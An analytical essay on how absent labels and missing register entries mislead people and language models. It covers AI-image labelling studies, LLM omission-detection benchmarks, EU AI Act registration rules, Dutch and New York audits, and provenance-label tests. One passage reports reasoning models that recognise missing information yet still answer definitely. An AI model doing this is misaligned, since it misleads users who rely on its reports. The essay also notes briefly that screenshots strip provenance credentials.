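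It is also unclear which ratings the paper counted as exposed to a label. Its regression formula includes every rating from the two labelled groups, but its text includes only those made after the participant had seen a label. The posts appeared in random order, so about a quarter of the unlabelled ones would have come up before the first label. If the analysis counted ratings of those posts as exposed, the effect on someone who had already seen a label would be nearer 0.025 than 0.019. The sample was also young and skilled at using the internet. Only 2% were 55 or older, compared with about 13% of German Instagram users, and older participants tended to find the AI images more believable.

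*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which a far larger sample, 11,044 respondents in total, judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe and share labelled posts, even when the claim was true.

In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) tested whether seeing labelled AI images made people more likely to think that a human had made the unlabelled AI images that followed. On average, they found almost no such "implied authenticity effect". They attribute this to two influences that cancelled out: the missing label made an image look more authentic, but having seen labelled fakes made people more suspicious of everything. The near-zero average is better supported than this explanation,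 because separating two opposed influences usually takes stronger assumptions than comparing two groups. The result also conflicts less with the German study than it first appears to, because that study also found no significant rise for unlabelled AI images.

It is therefore still uncertain how often a missing label leads people to accept an AI image as a photograph. The headline experiments give better evidence that people put more trust in items that should have carried a warning. The second experiment found a somewhat larger effect for false headlines than for true ones.

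The absence of a label can mislead people even when everything that should be labelled is. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged the claims in 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI image. One group saw no labels. A second saw labels on all the AI images and none of the human-made ones. For the third group, a third of the images were mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

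Having all four kinds made it possible to tell careful reading from reliance on the label. If labels prompted people to think harder about whether claims were true, their judgements should have improved on all four. If people took the label as a sign of falsehood, they would do better on false claims with AI images and true claims with human-made images, and worse on the other two. The results fitted the second pattern. Participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. One of the false posts used a human-made image to support a story about an unknown species at Chernobyl. Even a perfect scheme would have left it unlabelled, because the label only shows how the picture was made, while the reader wants to know whether the story is true. Similarly, a company may be correctly absent from a sanctions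 list and still be a fraud.

Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people. Some had not realised at first that labels could be wrong or missing. Once they knew, they often considered an unlabelled AI image worse than a label on a real photograph, and many said they would lose trust in the scheme if it made errors. A labelling system that admits it misses some images might therefore lose users who would have relied on it too much, along with some who would have used it well.

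### Silence in a laboratory game

Nobody was hiding anything from the participants in these surveys. Disclosure theory predicts that when a sender chooses to stay silent, receivers will assume the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player decides whether to disclose private information and another acts on what the first discloses. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. The senders seem to have known this, because how much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

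A developer with an unreported incident could make the same calculation about hospital buyers. In one way, the game gives more reason to be sceptical of silence than a registry does, because the sender always has the information, whereas a silent developer may not have looked.

Players in Jin and colleagues' game lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, and registry users seldom get any feedback. A bank clerk who clears a customer because a search found no match may never learn that the customer was a front for someone on the list. Telling users the outcomes of past clearances might make them more sceptical, but the game did not involve registries or professionals.

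Nearly all the survey subjects were lay people hired online for a single session. The German survey and the one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues each took a median of about ten minutes. Inspectors and compliance officers use the same registry every week, may know which parts are incomplete, and can lose their jobs for a wrong clearance. These differences should reduce misplaced trust, but they also have a queue of cases to close, which tends to increase it. The surveys cannot show which effect is stronger.

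They also measured beliefs and intentions to share. The hospital calculation instead requires the share of faulty products that a buyer still catches after a search returns no match. To estimate it, researchers could give procurement staff a set of products with known faults, have half the staff search an incomplete database first, and count the faults each half finds.

### What language models notice when something is gone

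Language models now do some of this checking, as when one model reviews a document that another has written. They might help a registry's staff find missing entries if they notice omissions, or repeat the hospital buyer's mistake much faster if they don't.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether language models can identify what has been removed from a text. The researchers removed about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, then gave each model the original and shortened versions and asked it to list what was missing. Across 4,302 such tasks, the best of 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed omissions and false reports of omissions. No model scored above 40 on the software changes. When the researchers instead inserted sentences from *Harry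 Potter* into poems, three of the models found nearly all of them, scoring about 99.5, but the same three scored between 30 and 74 at identifying lines removed from poems.

Fu and colleagues explain the result by attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a visible marker wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains support the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which makes the task easier for any reader. Whether or not attention is the cause, a model reading a list such as a registry does much better when someone has declared the gaps.

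Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suspect that one long missing passage is easier to reproduce than many scattered lines. If the finding carried over to registries, a list with a few omissions would be harder for a model to check than one with large gaps.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest, although 2025 models still topped the ranking on AbsenceBench's web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, in June 2026. A model that can run code can compare the two versions mechanically, and Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program would solve their tasks. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a result from May 2026 in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working through a code pipeline, scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 44.7 on software changes.

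AbsenceBench is easier than checking a registry in one respect, because the model gets a complete original to compare against. Nobody has a complete original of an incident database. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closer to the registry problem. It tests models as reviewers of answer keys, which are lists of every answer that should count as correct. The researchers either added a wrong entry or removed a right one, and the reviewer had to find the error from the list alone. Small models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, the ratio was only about 1.4 to 1.5, which looks like a large improvement.

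But GPT-5.1 also proposed additions to lists from which nothing was missing. A reviewer could catch every gap by calling every list incomplete, which wouldn't be useful, so the paper compares each detection rate with the rate of false alarms on intact lists. GPT-5.1's detection rate for omissions was no higher than its false-alarm rate on lists whose full contents were known, and it was lower on lists of synonyms. The model reliably detected wrong entries in both kinds of list. The more capable model suggested additions more often but was no better at finding what was missing. Staff at a registry that used such a model to look for gaps would get many suggestions and have to check each one against evidence from outside the list.

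*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. A judge can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote when the note leaves out an allergy. A panel reviewed the errors that models had proposed and confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses, 24.6% of the alleged fabrications and only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. The paper links these rates to how objectively a reader can check each type of claim, so the low figure for omissions may partly reflect disagreement over what a note has to include. It also explains that AbsenceBench's markers cannot help a judge, because anyone who could place the marker would already know what was missing.

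An automated search for better instructions found a prompt that helped. It told the judge to enumerate, so the judge could check whether each item was present instead of searching for what was absent. For a clinical note, the judge could list the patient's allergies, doses and symptoms from the consultation and then look for each one in the note, as an auditor does when testing for completeness.

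Models released in 2026 still make mistakes of this type with pictures. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), models had to say whether an essential part, such as the needle of a pressure gauge, was visible in 452 images from which it had been removed. Nine widely used vision models correctly answered "not visible" between 40% and 70% of the time, and five of them did so less than half the time. On the unedited originals, they were right 94% to 100% of the time. The researchers could tell edited images from originals more accurately from the internal state of one smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, than from its answers. After reasoning at length, the model gave the right answer for only 29% of the edited images. Information that something was wrong had apparently reached the model but was lost before it answered.

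Language models show a comparable gap. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tests models on questions that lack a fact needed to answer them. Leading models that do well on solvable questions often fail to decline these. Some recognise while reasoning that information is missing, then give a definite answer anyway. Further training with reinforcement learning made models better at both recognising missing information and declining to answer, but a gap between the two remained. A purchasing assistant that does this could note that an incident database is incomplete and still report that the X-ray software has a clean record.

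None of these tests requires a model to search a registry with unmarked gaps and then decide whether a product is safe. The closest is a variation in *MissingBench-Verified*, where the researchers told the models that a detector had failed to find the part in question. Every model became more likely to answer "not visible", and the shift was larger when the report came after the model had already answered. The report was correct for the edited images, so deferring to it helped. A model that deferred to an incident database in this way would be wrong whenever an incident had happened but nobody had entered it.

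## Comparing registers of AI systems with independent counts

These experiments measure how people and models interpret a missing entry, but not how many entries real registers lack. Measuring that requires an independent count of AI systems to check against the register. Auditors in the Netherlands have done this for government systems, and researchers in New York have tried to do it for hiring software. The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems is too new for such a check, because most of the registration requirements don't apply until December 2027. For now, the law that sets up the database is the best evidence about its gaps.

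### How a system gets into the EU database

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment (Annex I of the Act lists the product laws). Or it can serve one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Article 49 says who must register what, and Article 71 puts the European Commission in charge of the database. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the duties look like this:

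| Type of system | Who registers it | Who can see the entry |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under Annex III, most areas | The provider, and any public body that uses it | Everyone |
| In an Annex III area, but not high-risk in the provider's judgement | The provider | Everyone |
| In an Annex III area, for police, migration, asylum or border control | As in the first two rows | The Commission and the national authorities that supervise these uses |
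| High-risk, for critical infrastructure | A national register instead | Article 49 does not say |
| High-risk only as part of a regulated product | Nobody, under Article 49 | – |

The last row probably covers the hospital's X-ray software, which is likely to count as a medical device. Its maker does not have to enter it in the EU database unless it also falls under Annex III, for instance as a tool for triaging emergency patients. Without an entry, a search of the database would return no match, even if the software had missed many collapsed lungs.

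Private users do not have to register either. If a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants, the vendor must register the program, but the chain does not have to register its use. A rejected applicant could look up the program by name in the database but could not find out there which program, if any, had ranked the application. A city council that bought the same program would have to register its use, with a summary of its assessment of the effects on people's rights.

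A public entry gives the provider's name, the system's trade name and purpose, a short account of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. Entries for policing and migration systems go into a closed section and leave out the data, the logic and the instructions for use. A lawyer whose client may have faced an AI lie detector at a border will therefore find no match in the public section, whether or not the border force uses one. The law creates this silent gap. The Commission could turn it into a declared gap by publishing the number of closed entries in each area. This would reveal little about any one system, but neither article requires it.

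Police must register a live facial recognition system before using it in public places, except in urgent cases, when they can start using it first and register it "without undue delay". Even a supervisor with access to the closed section may therefore find no entry for a system that officers are already using.

### When a provider judges its own system not to be high-risk

Article 6(3) lets the provider of a system in an Annex III area conclude that it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already done, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

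A program that converts CVs to a standard layout would probably meet the first condition. A program that also highlights "relevant experience" is harder to classify. Its vendor can call this preparatory work, since a recruiter makes the decision, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the highlighted ones. The vendor makes the initial classification and has a reason to avoid the high-risk category, because the duties attached to it cost money.

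The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system and show it to any authority that asks. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification must investigate, and it can fine the provider if it finds that the system was misclassified to escape the rules. Article 80 suggests that authorities use the database to choose what to check.

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to drop the duty to register these self-exempted systems, though providers would still have had to document their assessments. The proposal was part of a package meant to cut the cost of complying with EU digital law, and the Commission said the change would lighten the burden for systems used only for narrow or procedural tasks. It argued that the package would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the scope of the regulated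 systems and the substantive requirements would stay the same.

That argument is right about the duties but doesn't explain how anyone would discover a breach. Suppose providers have 1,000 systems in the Annex III areas. They register 500 as high-risk and claim exemptions for the other 500, but 100 of those claims are wrong. If the exempted systems are in the database, an inspector who requests the files for a random 50 of them can expect to find about ten wrong claims and can estimate the error rate for all 500. Without those entries, the inspector sees only the 500 systems registered as high-risk and has no list of the others to sample from.

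The EU's data protection authorities objected on similar grounds. In January, the board of national data protection regulators and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) warned that deleting the duty to register would encourage providers to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". In February, 60 civil society groups, public bodies and individuals asked lawmakers to keep the duty. One signatory, the digital rights network EDRi, said in its statement *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission's own estimates put the saving at about €100 per company. That is very little compared with the loss of the inspector's list, although the estimate covers only the cost of registering, not the effects of the attention that an entry may bring.

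The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, keeps the duty to register these systems, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system, though they still have to name the condition they rely on. An entry for the CV program could state "preparatory task" without explaining why the highlighting does not influence the recruiter.

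These cuts make the entries less useful to an inspector. A Dutch official who wants to check self-exempted hiring tools sold in the Netherlands can no longer pick them out by country, and would have to ask each provider. Public bodies do not have to register their use of a self-exempted system, so the official cannot learn the country from their registrations either. For police and border systems, the entry also omits the condition for the exemption, so a supervisor has to request the provider's assessment to learn it. The supervisor still knows which provider to ask, which would not have been true under the Commission's proposal.

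### When the EU duties start

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm White & Case's client alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment delays the classification rules and the main high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

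The registration requirement in Article 49 of the Act has not been postponed, but it applies to systems that are high-risk, or that a provider has exempted, under classification rules that do not yet apply. Most providers will therefore have little to register before December 2027. Until then, a company's absence from the register is almost no evidence that it doesn't sell or use such a system.

Some gaps will last well beyond that date. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption covers a type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without new obligations. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no deadline for systems sold to private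 buyers.

A search in 2029 could return no match for a hiring program because the program is old enough to be exempt, because its vendor ignored the law, or because its vendor thinks it falls outside Annex III. The exemption may not last long for many AI products, since they change often, but it gives vendors a reason to describe each update as minor. The missing systems could also differ from the registered ones, because older designs never had to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, testing and human oversight.

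### The Dutch count of government AI

The Netherlands has a public Algorithm Register for government bodies. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested its completeness by asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433 systems, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the register.

The government replied that many of the missing systems did not belong in the register. In January 2025, State Secretary Szabó, the junior minister responsible, told a member of parliament that organisations need not register an experiment that has no effect on citizens or businesses, or a system whose effect is mainly indirect (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2025). He added that listing, assessing and registering systems takes time and staff.

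The Court's own figures give a rough idea of how much this reply could explain. It counted 167 systems as experimental and 141 as terminated, and found that about two-thirds of all systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text. If the experimental and terminated systems do not overlap, and if the two-thirds share also holds among the remaining systems, coverage under successively narrower rules would be:

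| Systems that belong in the register | Number | Share registered |
|---|---|---|
| All that the organisations named | 433 | 5% |
| All except experiments | 266 | At most 8% |
| All except experiments and terminated systems | 125 | At most 17% |
| Of those, only systems that directly affect the public | About 42 | At most about half |

The last three rows give upper limits because they assume that all 22 registered systems belong in the register. If some were experiments or internal tools, the true shares would be lower. The share varies tenfold depending on the rule chosen, but even on the reading most favourable to the government, the register lacked about half of the systems it was meant to show.

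The total of 433 comes from the organisations' answers, so the Court could not count systems that head office did not know about or did not regard as AI. Any such systems would be missing from both the register and the count, which would make the calculated coverage too high.

The register may also miss the systems that matter most. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, and they classified most of them as "minimal risk". The Court concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low risk because high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions. It did not report how many classifications were wrong, so its findings don't show whether this incentive led organisations to leave high-risk systems out of the register.

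Szabó did not share the Court's concern. He pointed out that regulators would be able to penalise organisations that failed to register a high-risk system or misjudged one. But penalties deter organisations only as far as they expect a regulator to notice. He also expected the EU rules he was relying on to apply to new high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment delayed that start by 16 months, and systems that Dutch agencies already have may not need to comply until 2030.

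In the meantime, the ministries had promised to enter at least their high-risk systems in the Dutch register by the end of 2025. Users can filter the register for high-risk systems, but the organisations choose the label themselves. A ministry could therefore keep its promise by registering every system it calls high-risk, and the filter would still miss any high-risk system that the ministry had put in a lower category. Testing the promise properly would require repeating the Court's count and having someone other than the ministry classify the systems.

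### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year for bias by race or sex, post the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city keeps no central list. The audits are spread over thousands of company websites, so anyone who wants to know whether an employer uses a covered tool has to search that employer's site.

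*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how well this works by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
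| With no such jobs open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The researchers explain that an employer without a published audit may still have complied, so nobody can conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only the one that gives it more weight has to publish an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the output, because that depends on meetings and habits inside the company.

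When a student found no audit, the website did not show whether the employer had violated the law. The employer might have had no such tool, decided that the law did not cover its tool, never heard of the law, or still been looking for an auditor. It might also have completed an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the student did not look. The researchers add that some employers may notify applicants only by email or post.

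The study calls this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider can count employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law. Dividing 18 by 391 gives the share of employers that posted an audit. Calculating the compliance rate would require the number of employers with covered tools, which nobody has. Even the 18 may include employers that did not have to publish an audit. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying it did not consider its tool covered.

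The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. These replies suggest that many audits are missing because employers decided the law did not cover them, although those who answered may differ from the hundreds who did not.

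The published audits were nearly all favourable. They report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects members of one group with how often it selects members of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in these audits were below 0.8.

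There is some evidence of selective omission, though the tools may have been fair. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The researchers also knew of an employer that, before the study began, had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer might have stopped using the tool. Selective omission could explain the numbers, but the interviews cannot show how common it is.

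Employers also have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. According to the study, the highest possible fine is $547,500 a year, and discrimination cases can cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who later sues it. The city acts mainly on complaints, and applicants who do not know that a tool was involved have no reason to complain.

An official check with access to more information does not necessarily do much better. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6% of them. One company may account for several instances, and some may involve employers whose tools the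 law does not cover. Still, the audit shows that when a regulator does not search thoroughly, its failure to find a problem can be as weak as evidence as any other search that finds no match.

New York's experience strengthens the case for the EU's rule on self-exempted systems. If the 23 employers who told the researchers that the law did not apply had been required to record that judgement publicly, anyone could have seen which of them had a borderline tool and which had none. New York's regulator could then have tested a sample of the borderline cases. But the EU rule applies to the vendor, which knows what the software does but may know little about how much weight each customer gives it. Two supermarket chains using the same CV program would share one entry, even if one let recruiters ignore the program's ranking and the other rejected everyone in the bottom half.

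### Registers in Britain, the United States and China

Other governments' registers are harder to test because the available counts measure different things. Britain, for example, asks public bodies to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reported that 37% of 87 public bodies surveyed, or about 32, had deployed AI. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reported that the public register had 33 records in January 2025.

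About one record per body would be poor coverage if most bodies ran several tools, but reasonable if most ran one. The two figures also can't be compared directly, because the survey took place more than a year before the count of records, and the register covers only tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly, so an internal tool might be rightly absent. To measure coverage, an auditor would have to get a list of tools from each body, decide which ones the rules cover, and check whether those are registered.

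US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined them in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and 15 of the 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate information about some of them. This is useful evidence about the quality of the entries, but much weaker evidence about uses that agencies left out altogether.

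China requires companies to file certain algorithms, including recommendation systems that could influence public opinion, with its internet regulator, which publishes lists of those filed. The lists show how many companies have filed, but calculating coverage also requires knowing how many should have filed.

### Proposals to register AI models

The registers so far cover uses of AI, such as hiring or welfare checks. Other proposals would register the most capable models, whatever people use them for. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argue that governments know only what developers choose to tell them. They point out that company formation, stockbroking, civilian nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous germs all require registration, and that a model registry would give officials a basis for enforcing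 existing rules such as export controls.

Under their plan, each country would set a threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers of models above it would have to tell a secure government office each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The office would not receive the model and would keep trade secrets confidential. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would at least lose its registration.

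The plan relies on customers to detect unregistered models. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal. Customers could ask a developer for proof of registration, so a developer missing from the registry would soon hear from them. The registry's contents could stay secret as long as customers could confirm that an entry existed.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, develop the idea further in *AI Model Registries*. They also want to enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, with fines on developers as a secondary measure. This order makes sense for a commercial developer, which may be able to absorb a fine but cannot do without customers.

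The registration rule is weakest for models with no law-abiding customers, because no buyer will ask for proof of registration. Examples are a model that a criminal group trains for its own use and one that a company uses only inside its laboratory. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most or all of those who comply will mean no harm. They see this as an advantage, because the rule would help reveal those who evade it, whom the authorities could then examine more closely. But a missing entry reveals a developer only if someone already knows that the model exists and looks for it in the register.

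A use ban should therefore give good coverage of models that companies sell openly, but much less of models that their makers keep private. The EU's separate duty to notify the Commission of models above a computing threshold also relies on developers to report, although the Commission can designate a model that it learns about in another way. It might learn about a private model from an employee who reports it, or from the chips and electricity used in training.

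## Planting AI content to test provenance records

The Dutch auditors and the New York students looked for systems that other people had built, and much of what they found depended on which systems the rules covered. Investigators can avoid that problem with AI-made pictures and videos by making the test item themselves. They generate a picture, post it on a platform that has promised to label AI content, and look for the label. If none appears, they can rule out the explanation that the picture was a photograph, because they made it with AI.

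### How a Content Credential works

Most of these tests involve a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its *Content Credential* is a signed record of a file's history, usually stored inside the file. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station and posts it on LinkedIn. According to C2PA's explainer, the credential should work like this:

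1. The generator writes a series of statements about the picture, such as which tool created it, when, and that the tool used AI. A camera can do the same for a photograph, and an editing program can add each later change.
2. The generator computes a *hash* of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the picture, and adds it to the record. This ties the record to one file, so a forger cannot move it to another picture unnoticed.
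3. The generator signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the record since.
4. LinkedIn's software repeats the hash and signature checks. A forger could make a key too, so the software also looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.
5. LinkedIn shows its users a label or icon, which they may be able to click for the details.

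A valid credential shows that a trusted signer made certain statements about a file, but those statements may still be false. The checks are also less dependable than the design suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that credentials can expire on unchanged files and that approved checking programs sometimes disagree.

The signal can get lost at three points. First, credentials are optional, so a toolmaker may never attach one. Second, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove the credential. A screenshot of the flooded station is a new file with the same picture but no history. Third, a platform may receive the credential and not show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main advocates, told Indicator, a publication that investigates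 digital deception, that platforms sometimes read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

In all of these cases the picture has no label, so the viewer cannot tell them apart or distinguish any of them from an ordinary photograph.

### How an invisible watermark differs

A watermark puts the signal into the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses on all its AI-generated images. After the generator produces a picture, a program called an encoder alters it in ways people should not notice. A second program, the decoder, later looks for the hidden pattern without needing the original. The designers built the watermark to survive everyday changes such as compression, so it may remain after an upload has removed the credential.

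Anyone can read a credential with free software, but reading a watermark requires access to the right decoder. The result is also a statistical judgement. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems at a setting where one unmarked image in 1,000 causes a false alarm. At that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked photographs would wrongly flag a million. A stricter setting would flag fewer, but it would miss more images with damaged watermarks. A negative result may therefore mean that the picture is a photograph, has a watermark too damaged to detect, or came from another company's generator.

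The two methods can support each other. C2PA's specification allows a watermark to point to a copy of the credential stored online, so a checking program can recover a credential that the file has lost. OpenAI's public checking page looks for both C2PA data and SynthID watermarks, and reports that it found no supported signal if it finds neither. The page includes a warning that it recognises only OpenAI's own output. A picture from another company's generator could therefore get the same result as an ordinary photograph. The page also accepts only images and audio, so it cannot check video.

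### What happened to the planted files

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that the file carried a credential with the words "Created using Generative AI", then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the eight kept the credential. Only YouTube gave any sign of the video's origin, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The description labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

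The reporters had checked the file first, so they knew the loss happened on the platforms and not at OpenAI. A single clip is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but eight removals out of eight suggest that removal was routine.

Indicator published a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks it put up 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, so poor coordination between rival companies cannot fully explain the missing labels.

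For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. C2PA membership was a poor guide to performance. Meta, which owns Instagram, sits on the group's steering committee, but its image generator did not appear to attach Content Credentials. TikTok joined the same committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

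Meta's generator used an older method, a plain tag in the file's metadata. The tag's vocabulary comes from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, which traced many of the failures to platforms looking for the wrong kind of signal:

| Maker of the image | Signal in the file | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credential | Not read | Labelled | Labelled |
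| Google | Content Credential, more complex version | Not read | Labelled | Missed |
| Meta | Plain metadata tag | Labelled some | Missed | Labelled |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed the files from one of the three makers, which would explain why both scored 67% if the test files were split about evenly. The score depends on the mix of files as well as on the platform. If half the files had come from Meta and a quarter from each of the others, LinkedIn would have scored 50% and Pinterest 75%. The rate that matters to users depends on which generators people use for the pictures they post, which the audit could not measure.

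The pattern also makes an average misleading for judging any single picture. On LinkedIn, a missing label was good evidence that an unaltered file had not come from OpenAI or Google, but no evidence about whether it had come from Meta.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploading output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals. That looks better than Indicator's results for the three platforms in both studies, but the studies used different tools, so a direct comparison is unreliable. The platforms also commonly removed the signals after upload. Someone who downloads a video without its signals and posts it elsewhere shares an unmarked file, even if the first platform labelled it correctly.

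A viewer who suspects that a picture is AI-generated can check it with the detector of the company that may have made it, if that company has one. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at thirteen companies with large audiences, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and the audio generator ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. A picture editor trying to rule out all thirteen companies could therefore use at most six detectors, and would have reason to doubt a negative result from five of them.

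### What planting cannot measure

A planted file gives unusually firm evidence of a failure because the tester knows how the file was made and can check its signals before posting it. The audits test completeness by looking up items that the testers supplied themselves. But the testers mostly used well-known tools whose makers had promised to mark their output. A person who wants to pass off a fake as real can choose a tool that adds no mark, or take a screenshot.

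Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-made, 150 with tools that mark their output and 50 with tools that don't. If the platform labels 100 of the 150 marked pictures (67%), then 100 of the 900 unlabelled pictures, or 11%, are AI-made. If it then fixes every fault and labels all 150 marked pictures, it will score 100% in a test that plants marked pictures, but 50 of the 850 unlabelled pictures, or 6%, will still be AI-made. If deceivers favour tools that don't mark their output, those 50 will include most of the harmful fakes, a selective omission that a perfect test score would not reveal.

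Testers could also plant unmarked files to see whether a platform has some other way of recognising them, such as software that looks for visual traces of AI. This would not show how many of the fakes in circulation are unmarked. To find that out, researchers have to examine content that other people posted.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts using keywords related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and had experts examine 500 of them. The platform had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified in these risk areas, compared with 61% of the planted files. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

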